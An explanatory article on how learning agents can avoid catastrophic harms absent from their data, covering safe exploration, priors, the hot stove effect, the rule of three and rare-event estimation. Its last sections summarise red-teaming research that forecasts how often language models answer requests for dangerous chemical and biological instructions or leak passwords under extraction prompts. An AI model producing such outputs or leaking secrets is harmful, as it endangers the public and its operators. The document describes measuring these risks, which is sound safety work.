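# How an agent can learn to avoid harm it has never observed

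## What does it mean to lack data about harm?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its situation, chooses actions, and can change its behaviour based on the results. It may be a robot, a program that controls industrial equipment, or software that sends messages and makes payments for its user. Many agents improve by trial and error, coming to favour the actions that have worked. Learning this way requires examples of failure as well as success. There may be no examples of the most serious failures, and an agent that caused one to learn from it would do the damage its designers wanted to prevent. How an agent could still learn to avoid such harm is a question for machine learning, statistics and decision theory.

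Much of the research is called "safe exploration". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists it among five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. The paper cites a sizable existing literature and describes safe exploration as arguably the most studied of the five. Its example is an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet to learn what happens.

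### Learning from outcomes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies learning by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo et al., 2026) describes its standard loop. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, and receives a reward, a number that is high when things go well. The environment then moves to a new state. The environment is everything the agent acts on, including the rules by which actions lead to outcomes. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, and it learns by revising this policy as its history of states, actions and rewards grows. Some agents also keep a world model, a handwritten or learned hypothesis that predicts what each action would lead to.

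Suppose an agent controls part of a chemical plant. It has opened valve A 1,000 times without trouble but has never opened valve B. Two world models fit everything the agent has observed. In one, opening B gains 1 unit every time. In the other, opening B ruptures a tank and loses 1,000 units.

With no data on B, the agent can only give each model a probability. Statisticians call the probabilities a learner holds before seeing data its prior, and those it holds afterwards its posterior. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a small case with two actions, each of which succeeds or fails at an unknown rate. For one of the actions, the learner starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, so its best guess is 1/2. One success moves the guess to 2/3; one failure would have moved it to 1/3. The guess about the other action does not change, because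 only an action's own trials count as evidence about it here. An agent that reasoned about the valves in the same way would by now be close to certain that A is sound, but its opinion of B would not have changed. A different prior could link the valves, say because the same firm made both, and then the record of A would bear on B, but that link would have come from whoever wrote the prior and not from the record of A.

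An agent that always picks the action that now looks best may never find out about B. The usual remedy is exploration, which means taking an action to learn what it does, even though another looks better. One common method picks the best-looking action most of the time and a random one otherwise. Another assumes unexplored actions are good until results show otherwise. Amodei and colleagues point out that neither method tries to avoid dangerous actions. In the plant, an agent using the random method eventually opens B, and one using the optimistic method probably opens it soon.

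Researchers often score a learner by its regret, the gap between what the agent achieved and what a reference policy would have achieved. If B is harmless and the reference policy opens it at every step, an agent that leaves B shut adds 1 unit of regret per step. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that regret can be small against a poor reference policy without the result being useful. If the reference is an operator who never touches B, the agent has no regret for leaving it shut, however much it forgoes. Gazi and colleagues note that nobody can observe the true regret in a real deployment, because that would require knowing the best achievable result.

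A further difficulty is that theorists usually ask for regret per step to shrink towards zero over time. One rupture in a million steps adds only a thousandth of a unit per step, so an agent can meet this standard and still burst the tank. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object to the standard because it permits mistakes of any severity as long as average regret still tends to zero. They use "catastrophe" for any harm that nobody can repair or make up for later, including fairly small cases such as a serious medical error or a crashed robotic vehicle. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot compensate for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards.

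Software agents face smaller versions of this problem. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) lists deleting a record, submitting a form, sending a message and committing a payment among the actions an agent may be unable to reverse, and adds that taking such an action early can limit the corrections available later in the same task. Whether deleting a record is catastrophic depends on whether somebody kept a backup. The ruptured tank has no backup. Counting the rupture as a loss of 1,000 units makes arithmetic possible, but 1,000 good openings afterwards would not repair the tank.

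### Why a harm may be missing from the data

An agent's data can lack any instance of a harm for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ with them.

The harm may be rare. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, observe that dangerous moments on the road are so infrequent that most driving data contain very little information about them. They report that in safety-critical perception tasks, common kinds of example often outnumber scarce ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for correcting an imbalance usually handle less than a thousand to one. Collecting more driving data helps less than one might hope, because a neural network learns by estimating from a batch of examples how to adjust its parameters, and ordinary driving adds noise to that estimate while contributing little guidance. Under simplifying assumptions, Liu and Feng prove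 that if critical events make up one example in a million, the variance of the estimate is at least a million times what it would be with ordinary driving left out of the calculation. Valve A could have a fault of this type. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 openings would very probably not have occurred in the first 1,000, although it would eventually occur if the agent kept opening the valve.

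However many more times the agent opens valve A, it will learn nothing about valve B. No fault in B, common or rare, can appear in the record, because the agent has never taken the action that would cause it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) makes this point about agents that learn without a world model: lacking prior knowledge, such an agent will not avoid a catastrophic action unless it has tried that action, or a similar one, and learned from the bad result. There are often good reasons for such gaps. Gazi and colleagues review systems that send people health prompts or tutor students, where the risk of harming someone, burdening them or driving them away limits what the system may try. These limits protect people, but they also leave the system without data on the actions they rule out.

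Prevention produces a more misleading record, because the dangerous choice may appear in it many times. Suppose the agent had commanded B to open forty times and a mechanical interlock had held it shut each time. A log of commands and outcomes would contain forty commands to open B and no damage to the tank. An agent that learned from this log could conclude that commanding B to open is harmless, which is true only while the interlock works.

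Saunders and colleagues deliberately created a situation like this. A person watched an agent play Atari video games for about four and a half hours, blocked each action that was about to lead to an outcome the experimenters had declared catastrophic, and substituted a safe action. The agent received a penalty for each block, and the experimenters recorded whether the person had blocked each action. These labels kept a trace of the harm that a log of outcomes alone would have lost, but each label is a person's forecast of what the action would have done rather than an observation of the outcome.

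### How likely, and whether possible at all

Missing data can leave an agent ignorant in more than one way. Suppose the plant agent holds both world models of valve B and gives the rupture model a probability *p*. Opening B once then brings an average of (1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 1,000 units, which is positive only if *p* is below 1 in 1,001. The threshold would be higher if we also counted the gains from later openings should B prove harmless. The agent may have no good grounds for any particular *p*, but it does represent the possibility of a rupture, and it can work out that even a small probability of one is a reason to keep B shut.

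Now suppose that every world model the agent holds describes only how fast liquid runs through B, and that none includes the tank. The agent has made no judgement about ruptures, not even that they are unlikely, and in practice this has the same effect as setting *p* to zero. More ordinary data will not correct the omission. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for turning a prior into a posterior, multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis predicted the data and then rescales the results, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. According to Plaut and colleagues, one of the awkward requirements of Bayesian learning is that the prior must contain the true world model, or at least an approximation to it.

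In an intermediate case, the agent knows that tanks can rupture but not what causes a rupture. It might then be cautious about the wrong actions, taking care with the tank's own controls but not with B, three rooms away.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) gives an example that comes close to a harm outside the agent's hypotheses. A cleaning robot that has never encountered pets arrives in an office that has some and tries to wash them with soap. The robot may have plenty of accurate data on soap, but a better estimate of how soap acts on floors would not help, because the robot has no hypothesis in which soap hurts a pet. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a system's training or testing and those it meets in use. The paper warns that under such a shift a system may perform badly while wrongly assuming that it performs well. For unobserved harm,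 the wrong assumption is more worrying than the bad performance, because an agent that registers no doubt has no reason to stop.

### Data that only the harm itself would produce

An agent can collect the data it lacks on most subjects, but the data that would teach it about a catastrophe come from the event it has to avoid. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) states that the agent needs to "learn about unsafe states without visiting them".

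An agent can safely learn from its mistakes in a video game, since a lost life does no real harm and the game restarts. The Atari experiments by Saunders and colleagues give some idea of how much harm ordinary trial and error would do elsewhere. An agent that learned without any oversight caused more than ten thousand of the events the experimenters had defined as catastrophes in each of three games. Agents that were penalized for every catastrophe but never blocked caused far fewer, yet the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games. In Pong, the experimenters traced the continuing catastrophes to forgetting, because the agent had to cause one from time to time to relearn how bad it was. Storing early accidents and continuing to train on them might prevent this forgetting, but the agent would still have to cause those accidents first.

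Data about dangerous driving is scarce partly because vehicles already drive safely. Liu and Feng remark that a vehicle that drives more safely meets fewer dangerous situations, and so has fewer examples to improve from.

Theory has mostly avoided the conflict by assuming that catastrophe is impossible. According to Plaut and colleagues, trial-and-error methods work only under that assumption. They describe several forms of it, none of which holds in a chemical plant: the agent's actions have no lasting effect, every effect is reversible, or somebody regularly resets the agent to a fresh start.

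Amodei and colleagues were more hopeful, because an agent can learn about a harm without undergoing it. Someone who wants to learn about tigers, they wrote, could buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and it takes very little prior knowledge to see which is safer. But the example also depends on earlier knowledge, since the buyer already suspects that tigers are dangerous, and the book exists because other people encountered tigers and wrote down what happened. For valve B, the book might be a manual, an engineer who knows the piping, or a simulator of the plant. How useful each was would depend on how well the engineer, or whoever wrote the manual or built the simulator, understood the tank.

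Without any of these, the agent is close to the position that *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls "Heaven or Hell". In that position, one action leads to high reward for ever, another leads to low reward for ever, and the agent cannot tell which is which without further assumptions.

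## Why can experience not reveal which untried action is harmful?

No learning algorithm can solve the "Heaven or Hell" problem that Plaut and colleagues describe. The agent has two actions and has tried neither. One leads to Heaven, where it earns 1 unit at every step, and the other leads to Hell, where it earns nothing. The agent can't leave either place once it arrives.

### Two worlds with the same history

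In one possible world, World X, action 1 leads to Heaven and action 2 to Hell. In another, World Y, the outcomes are swapped. The two worlds are otherwise identical, including in everything the agent has observed so far.

An algorithm uses the agent's observations to select an action or assign a probability to each action. The observations are the same in both worlds, so the probabilities must be the same too. Let *q* be the probability that the agent picks action 1, let *T* be the number of steps, and measure regret against a reference policy that goes straight to Heaven. An agent that chooses wrongly loses 1 unit at every step after the first, or *T* − 1 units in total. Its expected regret is therefore (1 − *q*)(*T* − 1) in World X and *q*(*T* − 1) in World Y. These add up to *T* − 1 for any *q*, so expected regret is at least half of that in at least one of the worlds. Half is about 500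 units over 1,000 steps and about 500,000 over a million, so regret per step does not shrink towards zero as *T* grows.

The argument applies to any algorithm that acts on what it has observed. More computing power would not help, and a longer record would help only if it differed between the two worlds. The agent learns which world it is in after only one step, but by then it can no longer use the knowledge.

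The problem remains even when the agent can decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* studies a case in which the agent may always do nothing and earn zero, but doing nothing does not show it what acting would have brought. The same argument applies to the two world models of valve B. Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps. Until it first opens B, it observes the same things in both worlds, so the probability *e* that it ever opens B is the same in both. The expected loss is at least 1,000 × *e* in the world where B is dangerous. In the world where B is harmless, it is at least 1,000 × (1 − *e*), because the agent leaves B shut throughout with probability 1 − *e*. These bounds sum to 1,000, so at least one of them is 500 or more.

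This version depends on the size of the harm. If the plant ran for a million steps and a rupture still caused a loss of only 1,000 units, the agent could open B once with little effect on its average. The theorem in *Learning When Not to Learn* rules this out by letting the possible loss grow with the number of steps. In Heaven or Hell the loss grows without that assumption, because Hell never ends. The impossibility therefore applies to harms that are large compared with everything the agent could earn afterwards.

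### The prior decides

So far, we have required the agent to do well in both worlds. A Bayesian agent aims only to do well on average over the worlds it considers possible, weighted by how probable it thinks each one is. It can always do this, but which untried action it avoids then depends on those weights, because experience can't show which one is harmful.

Suppose the plant agent initially believes there is a 1% probability that opening valve B ruptures the tank, and both of its world models make the same predictions about valve A. The agent then opens A safely 1,000 times. Both models predicted these results equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged. The probability that opening B ruptures the tank is still 1%, and it would still be 1% after a million safe openings of A.

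If leaving B shut earns nothing, an agent that looks one step ahead expects 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01 units from opening it. Nothing the agent later observes will change this figure, so it never opens B. An agent with a prior of 0.01% expects 0.9999 − 0.1, or about +0.90 units, and opens B straight away. Both agents have the same record and apply Bayes' rule correctly, but they act differently because they started with different priors, which neither got from experience.

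Looking further ahead changes an agent's threshold for opening B without giving it any more evidence. An agent that would open B eleven times if the first opening went well expects 0.99 × 11 − 10, or +0.89 units, so it opens B even with the 1% prior. It does so because it has more to gain from a harmless B than the agent that keeps B shut.

The agent can learn about B from A's record once its models connect the two valves. Suppose both came from the same casting, and a flaw in the casting would rupture the tank as soon as B opened but would make A fail only about once in 200 openings. With the flaw, A would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 1,000 openings without failing. After A opens safely 1,000 times, the probability of the flaw falls from 1% to about 0.007%, the expected gain from opening B rises to about +0.93, and the agent opens it. If the flaw would make A fail only once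 in 100,000 openings, the same record leaves the probability at about 0.99%, and the agent keeps B shut.

Opening A safely can also show that B is dangerous, if the agent knows that exactly one of the valves feeds a tank too weak to take the pressure. So a record of safe openings of A can make B seem safer, more dangerous, or no different, and the agent can't tell from that record which conclusion is right.

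If an agent gives a model a prior of exactly zero, no warning sign can raise it, and neither can the accident itself. Suppose B ruptures the tank. An agent that had given the rupture model one chance in a billion would now be certain of it, provided that none of its other models allowed for what it observed. An agent that had given it zero would have no model that fits, and applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing zero by zero. If that agent also had a model in which the gauges fail, it would conclude that the gauges had failed. Both agents lose the tank, but only the one with the tiny prior would leave the same valve alone in the next plant.

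### Mistakes that nothing corrects

If the agent with the 1% prior is wrong about B, it will stay wrong, because only opening the valve would expose the mistake. The agent with the 0.01% prior will open the valve, so it will find out if it is wrong. Denrell and March (2001) called this asymmetry the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The image comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

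Denrell and March, writing about people and organisations, showed that any learner that repeats what has worked becomes biased against alternatives that at first appear worse than they are, especially risky and novel ones. An apparent dislike of risk may therefore come from how the learner gathers information. They also found that the bias weakens when learning is slow or imprecise, or when memory is unreliable, because the learner then returns more often to alternatives it had rejected. However, it also persists longer with alternatives that really are poor. That may be a fair trade for most choices, but in the plant it could mean opening B.

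A learner can come to underestimate an option without avoiding it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives an example in which an option's payoffs vary around an average of zero. A learner samples the option twice, then takes ten more samples if the average so far is above zero and only one more otherwise. After a lucky start averaging +1, the ten extra samples bring the expected average down to 1/6. After an unlucky start averaging −1, the one extra sample raises it only to −2/3. If the payoffs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of the final averages across all learners is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end with a negative average. With a standard deviation of 5, the mean falls to −0.705. This bias arises even though each learner correctly averages the payoffs it observed.

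A Bayesian learner gives three results less weight than twelve, which helps up to a point. Denrell proves that the average belief across all such learners equals the average of their prior, because a rational learner would already have made any revision it could foresee. Yet when the prior and the payoffs both follow normal distributions, and the learner samples an option more the better it looks, most learners still end up below that average, while a minority ends up far enough above it to balance them. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter, also says that even a rational algorithm can be subject to the bias. The bias fades as samples accumulate, but it persists for an option the agent has stopped sampling.

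Experiments on people show how durable such beliefs can be. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, use the term "learning trap" for a false belief that stays stable even with extensive experience. Hayes, Young and colleagues, in *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning*, set such a trap for 174 adults, who played beekeepers collecting honey. Visiting a hive of friendly bees earned players 1 point, and visiting a hive of dangerous bees lost them 3. If they avoided a hive, they earned nothing and did not find out which kind it was. Whether bees were dangerous depended on two of their features, and only one of the four combinations was dangerous. After 64 rounds, 34.5% of the players had found the correct rule. Another 32.2% had settled on a simpler rule that used only one feature. They avoided every dangerous hive but also a third of the friendly ones, and because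 they avoided those friendly hives, they saw no evidence that their rule was wrong.

The experimenters then let players watch the choices, but not the results, of another player, who was in fact simulated. Nearly 40% of the trapped players who watched someone using the correct rule then found it themselves. Of those who watched someone using the same mistaken rule they were using, 93.3% kept it. Players could infer the correct rule from someone else's choices, but they still had to confirm it by approaching a hive they had been avoiding, at a risk of 3 points. An agent that watched someone else open valve B without learning the result would have to take a much larger risk to confirm what it had inferred.

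Avoiding losses may itself make false beliefs more persistent. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) offered people two bags with identical contents, after lopsided opening draws meant to suggest that one bag was better. They found no lasting bias when draws could win money but not lose it, but when draws could lose money but not win it, they found signs of bias both in the bags people chose and in the odds they later estimated. The usual account of the hot stove effect predicts no such difference, because it depends only on how the options compare with each other. An agent that also works only with differences in reward would have no reason to show it, so this result may be specific to human psychology. The basic asymmetry is more general and can arise in any learner that gets results only from the option it chooses and chooses according to what it expects.

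### Harm that treatment kept out of the record

When an agent stays away from B, its data has a visible gap, but medical records can mislead without one. In the mid-1990s, a large project on machine learning in healthcare tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one system in the project learned the surprising rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying.

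The rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A talk abstract on the case, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. But the project's goal was to use the predictions to decide whom to admit. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthmatic patients home without the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

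This is the same problem as in Heaven or Hell, with patients in place of valves. Suppose, for illustration, that all the asthmatic patients in the records received intensive care and 5% of them died. Those records fit a world in which 5% would also have died at home, and they equally fit one in which 40% would have. Adding more patients who received the same care would not show which is true. Testing a model on patients held back from its training, the usual check, would not help either, because hospitals had treated those patients in the same way. Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and it learned the asthma pattern again.

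Doctors could recognise the rule as a product of treatment because they knew that asthma is a serious risk in pneumonia. The project's neural networks were more accurate than its simpler models, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They could have repaired the asthma error, but they worried that nobody could inspect the networks for others like it. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The newer model of Caruana and colleagues shows the contribution of each patient characteristic as a graph, which an expert can delete or redraw. Caruana and colleagues suspect that treatment also explains why chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk.

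Such repairs depend on somebody finding the pattern odd. An expert who had no view about a characteristic, or the wrong view, would probably miss the error. Recording who had received intensive care would help diagnose the problem, but if nearly all asthmatic patients had received it, there would be few untreated ones to compare them with. Getting that comparison would mean withholding care from some patients at random, and Caruana and colleagues note that changing or randomising care to get better data is usually unethical.

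Researchers in machine learning call a related difficulty the "selective labels" problem. A label is the outcome that a model learns to predict, and labels are selective when earlier decisions determined which outcomes anyone could observe. A bank that rejects a loan application never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid, so its records contain repayments and defaults only for the people it accepted. In the hot stove effect, the learner's own choices determine which outcomes it observes. The pneumonia records are a slightly different case, because they contained outcomes for asthmatic patients but not the outcome of sending such a patient home, which was the decision the model was supposed to inform. This gap is arguably harder to notice than a missing label, because an asthmatic patient's file has a recovery recorded where a rejected applicant's file has a blank.

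### Assumptions that break the tie

No algorithm can do well in every version of Heaven or Hell, so every method with a guarantee must assume something that rules out some versions. Plaut and colleagues sort these assumptions into three types: that errors are recoverable, that the agent is given knowledge in advance, and that it gets outside help.

If errors are recoverable, as is usually assumed, the agent can leave Hell, so it can try both actions and settle on the better one. *Learning When Not to Learn* points out that a limit on the size of losses serves the same purpose where choices have no lasting effects, because the agent can eventually make up for any loss. Plaut and colleagues also identify a less obvious form of the assumption, which changes how performance is measured. Some studies compare the agent with what the reference policy would have achieved from the agent's current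 state, not from its starting state. By that measure, an agent in Hell is doing perfectly well, since no action available there would earn more. Plaut and colleagues instead start both from the same state and let each follow its own path, so an agent in Hell is penalized for everything it could have earned in Heaven.

A smaller body of work gives the agent knowledge in advance. In the strongest version, the agent knows exactly which actions cause a catastrophe. This solves the problem, but only because somebody else has already done the learning. In weaker versions, the agent knows one safe policy and has to discover what else is safe. *Learning When Not to Learn* observes that these methods generally also rely on the safe policy staying within the safety limit by a known margin, and on no single violation exceeding a certain size. With both, the agent can calculate how often it may experiment.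 For the plant, somebody would have to set an upper bound on the damage from a ruptured tank, and a bound low enough to permit experiments would come close to assuming again that the damage is recoverable.

Outside help is even rarer in the theoretical literature. A mentor is a person or trusted policy that the agent can ask what to do. When experience gives the agent no reason to prefer either of two actions, the mentor can say which is better. The mentor must have got this knowledge somewhere, and may be wrong, but the agent does not have to cause an accident to learn it.

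Advance knowledge and advice both concern particular situations, and an agent outside a laboratory will hardly ever meet exactly the same situation twice. Plaut and colleagues therefore add an assumption about similarity, which they call local generalization. Let μ(*s*, *a*) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*, and let π(*s*) be the action the mentor would take there. The assumption is that for any two situations *s* and *s*′,

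|μ(*s*, π(*s*)) − μ(*s*, π(*s*′))| ≤ *L* × (the distance between *s* and *s*′),

where *L* is a fixed number. In words, using advice meant for a different situation changes the chance of safety by an amount that shrinks as the situations get closer. Their example is a spot on an X-ray, where 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably indicate much the same risk of cancer. If *L* were 0.1 per millimetre, applying the advice for the smaller spot to the larger one could add at most one percentage point to the risk.

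Plaut and colleagues report that without this assumption, even an agent with a mentor cannot avoid catastrophe. It is also a strong assumption. If the risk jumped sharply at 3 mm, the two spots would not be similar, and a description of the X-ray that recorded size as a single number would put them too close together. The agent needs to measure how far its present situation is from the nearest one it has asked about, though it does not need to know *L* or have a full description of this kind. Plaut and colleagues' proof assumes that these measurements are perfect, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Nobody has yet built such a detector.

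Valves A and B might be the same model, installed in the same year. They would then look nearly identical in a description based on the maintenance file, but very different in one based on the pipework, because only B leads to the tank. The agent cannot learn which description to use from a thousand safe openings of A. If it relied on the maintenance file, it would treat those openings as evidence that B was safe.

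## How much does a record without accidents show?

A thousand safe openings of valve A are evidence about the safety of opening A, though they don't show that valve B is safe to open. A short calculation gives the strength of the evidence about A.

### The rule of three

Suppose valve A fails with the same unknown probability *p* every time the agent opens it, whatever happened before. It then gets through *n* openings without failing with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The larger *p* is, the less likely a long clean run becomes, so a clean run counts against large values of *p*. By convention, statisticians often reject any value that would have given the observed run less than a 5% chance. The borderline value satisfies

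(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability after *n* trials without a failure, is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For valve A, the bound is 3 in 1,000, far too high to exclude a fault that occurs once in 100,000 openings. For valve B, *n* is zero, so the rule can't exclude any failure probability.

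The bound is the highest failure rate that the record does not rule out at 95% confidence, and the true rate may be much lower. The probability that *p* is below 3/*n* depends on a prior, so the bound alone does not show that this probability is 95%. It is close to 95% for a learner that starts by treating every value of *p* as equally plausible, but it can be very different under other priors.

By this rule, software that many people use needs more testing. If a program passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000, which allows 300 failures a day at a million uses a day. A program that would fail 100 times a day at that level of use has a 37% chance of passing all 10,000 tests. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 3 million tests without a failure, and lowering it to one a year would take about 1.1 billion.

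These figures are also valid only if the tests are independent. If the 10,000 tests were 100 questions asked 100 times each, and success depended only on the question, the record would amount to 100 independent trials. The bound would then be 3%, or 30,000 failures a day.

### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because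 that much precision requires observing nearly a hundred deaths.

Driverless fleets have covered many more miles since 2016. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for the robotaxi company Waymo, compared its driverless cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025. They found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. Serious injuries are common enough to support a comparison over that distance, but deaths are not. The human rate implies about 0.6 deaths, so a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 54% chance of having none. The fleet has driven much further since then, but its software has also changed, and miles driven by an old version are evidence about a new one only to the extent that the two drive alike.

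### Kinds of accident that nobody has seen

The rule of three applies only when there is a named failure to count. The plant's managers may also want to know how likely the next incident is to be of a kind nobody has listed. The statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate this probability in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

Suppose the plant's log contains 1,000 incidents, sorted into kinds, and 12 of those kinds appear exactly once. If one incident is removed at random, there is a 1.2% chance that it is one of those 12 and has no match among the other 999. If the plant goes on as before, the 1,001st incident should have roughly the same probability of being a new kind. The Good-Turing estimate of this probability is the number of kinds seen once divided by the total number of events.

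The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the probability of any one kind that is missing from the log. This is consistent with the 1.2%, which can be divided among many unseen kinds.

The estimate depends on how finely the clerk sorts the incidents. If the clerk filed each leak under the valve that leaked, more kinds would appear only once, and the estimate would rise although nothing in the plant had changed. The estimate also doesn't show which new kind will come next or how bad it will be. The whole 1.2% might be dripping taps, or a small part of it might be the rupture, and the count of 12 would be the same. And if the plant's rules have so far kept valve B shut, the estimate covers incidents under those rules, and opening B would change the conditions under which the log was made.

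### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Both calculations use only one fact about each event, either whether it was a failure or what kind of incident it was. Testers of language models can learn more from each test. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and before selecting each one it computes a probability for every possible token. A tester can use these probabilities, or give the model the same prompt hundreds of times, to estimate the chance of a harmful reply even when a single try would almost certainly produce a harmless one.

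Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They use the riskiest prompts in a small test set to forecast the elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt in a much larger set. Suppose that probability is 10^−6 for the riskiest prompt in 100 and 10^−4 for the riskiest in 1,000. The method assumes that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two thirds. The forecast would then be about 10^−2.67, or 1 in 460, for the riskiest prompt in 10,000, and about 10^−1.78, or 1 in 60, for the riskiest in 100,000.

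The researchers convert each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is, fit a straight line, and extend it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line, because the highest values of many distributions follow one of a few standard patterns.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A second model wrote 100,000 requests for each. From sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 requests, the method forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts were much further off. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.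 The method forecast too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but gives a much lower number than the chance of any harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests and searched them for a keyword that indicated a harmful answer. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time. They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single request is risky. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, there is a 63% chance that at least one will succeed.

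The larger sets in these experiments were at most about a thousand times the size of the test sets, and the requests in both came from the same source. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts labeled toxic in a public collection, and measured the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, they fitted the line to 250 prompts, and the riskiest of 2,050 others was about 60 times as risky as forecast.

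The researchers trace the forecast errors to several causes. Chance variation in the test set usually pushes the forecast up. If the true relationship curves away from a straight line, the forecast can err in either direction. The most worrying cause is a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test set, because the line then describes only the common kinds. In a game where users try to extract a password from a model, the researchers set one rare kind to make up 0.32% of all prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of that kind, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one.

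A better way of drawing the line would not solve this. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecaster can predict the rare scores from the common inputs alone. This is the same as the two-worlds argument about Heaven and Hell, with kinds of prompt in place of actions.

So they propose changing the model instead, by training it until its riskiest cases follow the line. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. The result depended on a safeguard in the training. Without it, and with a fixed division of the prompts into test and deployment sets, the squared error still fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5, so the model became easier to forecast partly by becoming more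 dangerous. The method also needs scores on large sets of prompts during training, so somebody still has to test on a large scale at least once.

Extrapolation can work only if the score rises before the failure occurs. For example, the probability that a model gives a harmful answer may climb from one in a billion to one in a thousand long before a test produces one. Similarly, a tank may creak or bulge as the pressure rises. But if the tank shows no change until it bursts, every test below the bursting pressure gets the same score, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

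### Making the rare output common

Importance sampling estimates the rate of a rare failure by making the failure more common in testing and then correcting for the change. Suppose one prompt in a million makes a model produce a forbidden word. The tester draws prompts from an altered source in which each such prompt is 100,000 times as common, so that together they make up one in ten, and counts each forbidden word as 1/100,000 of a failure. A thousand draws then give about 100 forbidden words, which count as 0.001 failures. Dividing by the thousand draws gives the true rate of one in a million. The same number of draws from the original source would almost certainly have produced no forbidden words.

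The correction works only for failures that the altered source can produce. If three quarters of the dangerous prompts were of a kind the source hardly ever drew, the estimate would usually be about a quarter of the true value, and the sample would contain no sign of the error.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with other methods on three small language models. Each method estimated how often a model would choose a given token next after a random prompt, such as a string of unrelated English words. Wu and Hilton picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. To check the estimates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind. The methods got 65,536 runs each, in most cases too few to find the token even once by simple counting.

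Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, and the best of the other methods also beat simple counting. The check was unusually direct, although at the rarest end 4.3 billion prompts contain only about four examples. The task was much easier than a real one, because each failure was a single token that anyone could filter out and every token in a prompt was drawn independently of the others. Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to tokens whose true probabilities they already knew. A tester with a real model would not have those probabilities and so could not fit the formula. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) objects to this adjustment and proposes scoring rules that do not need it.

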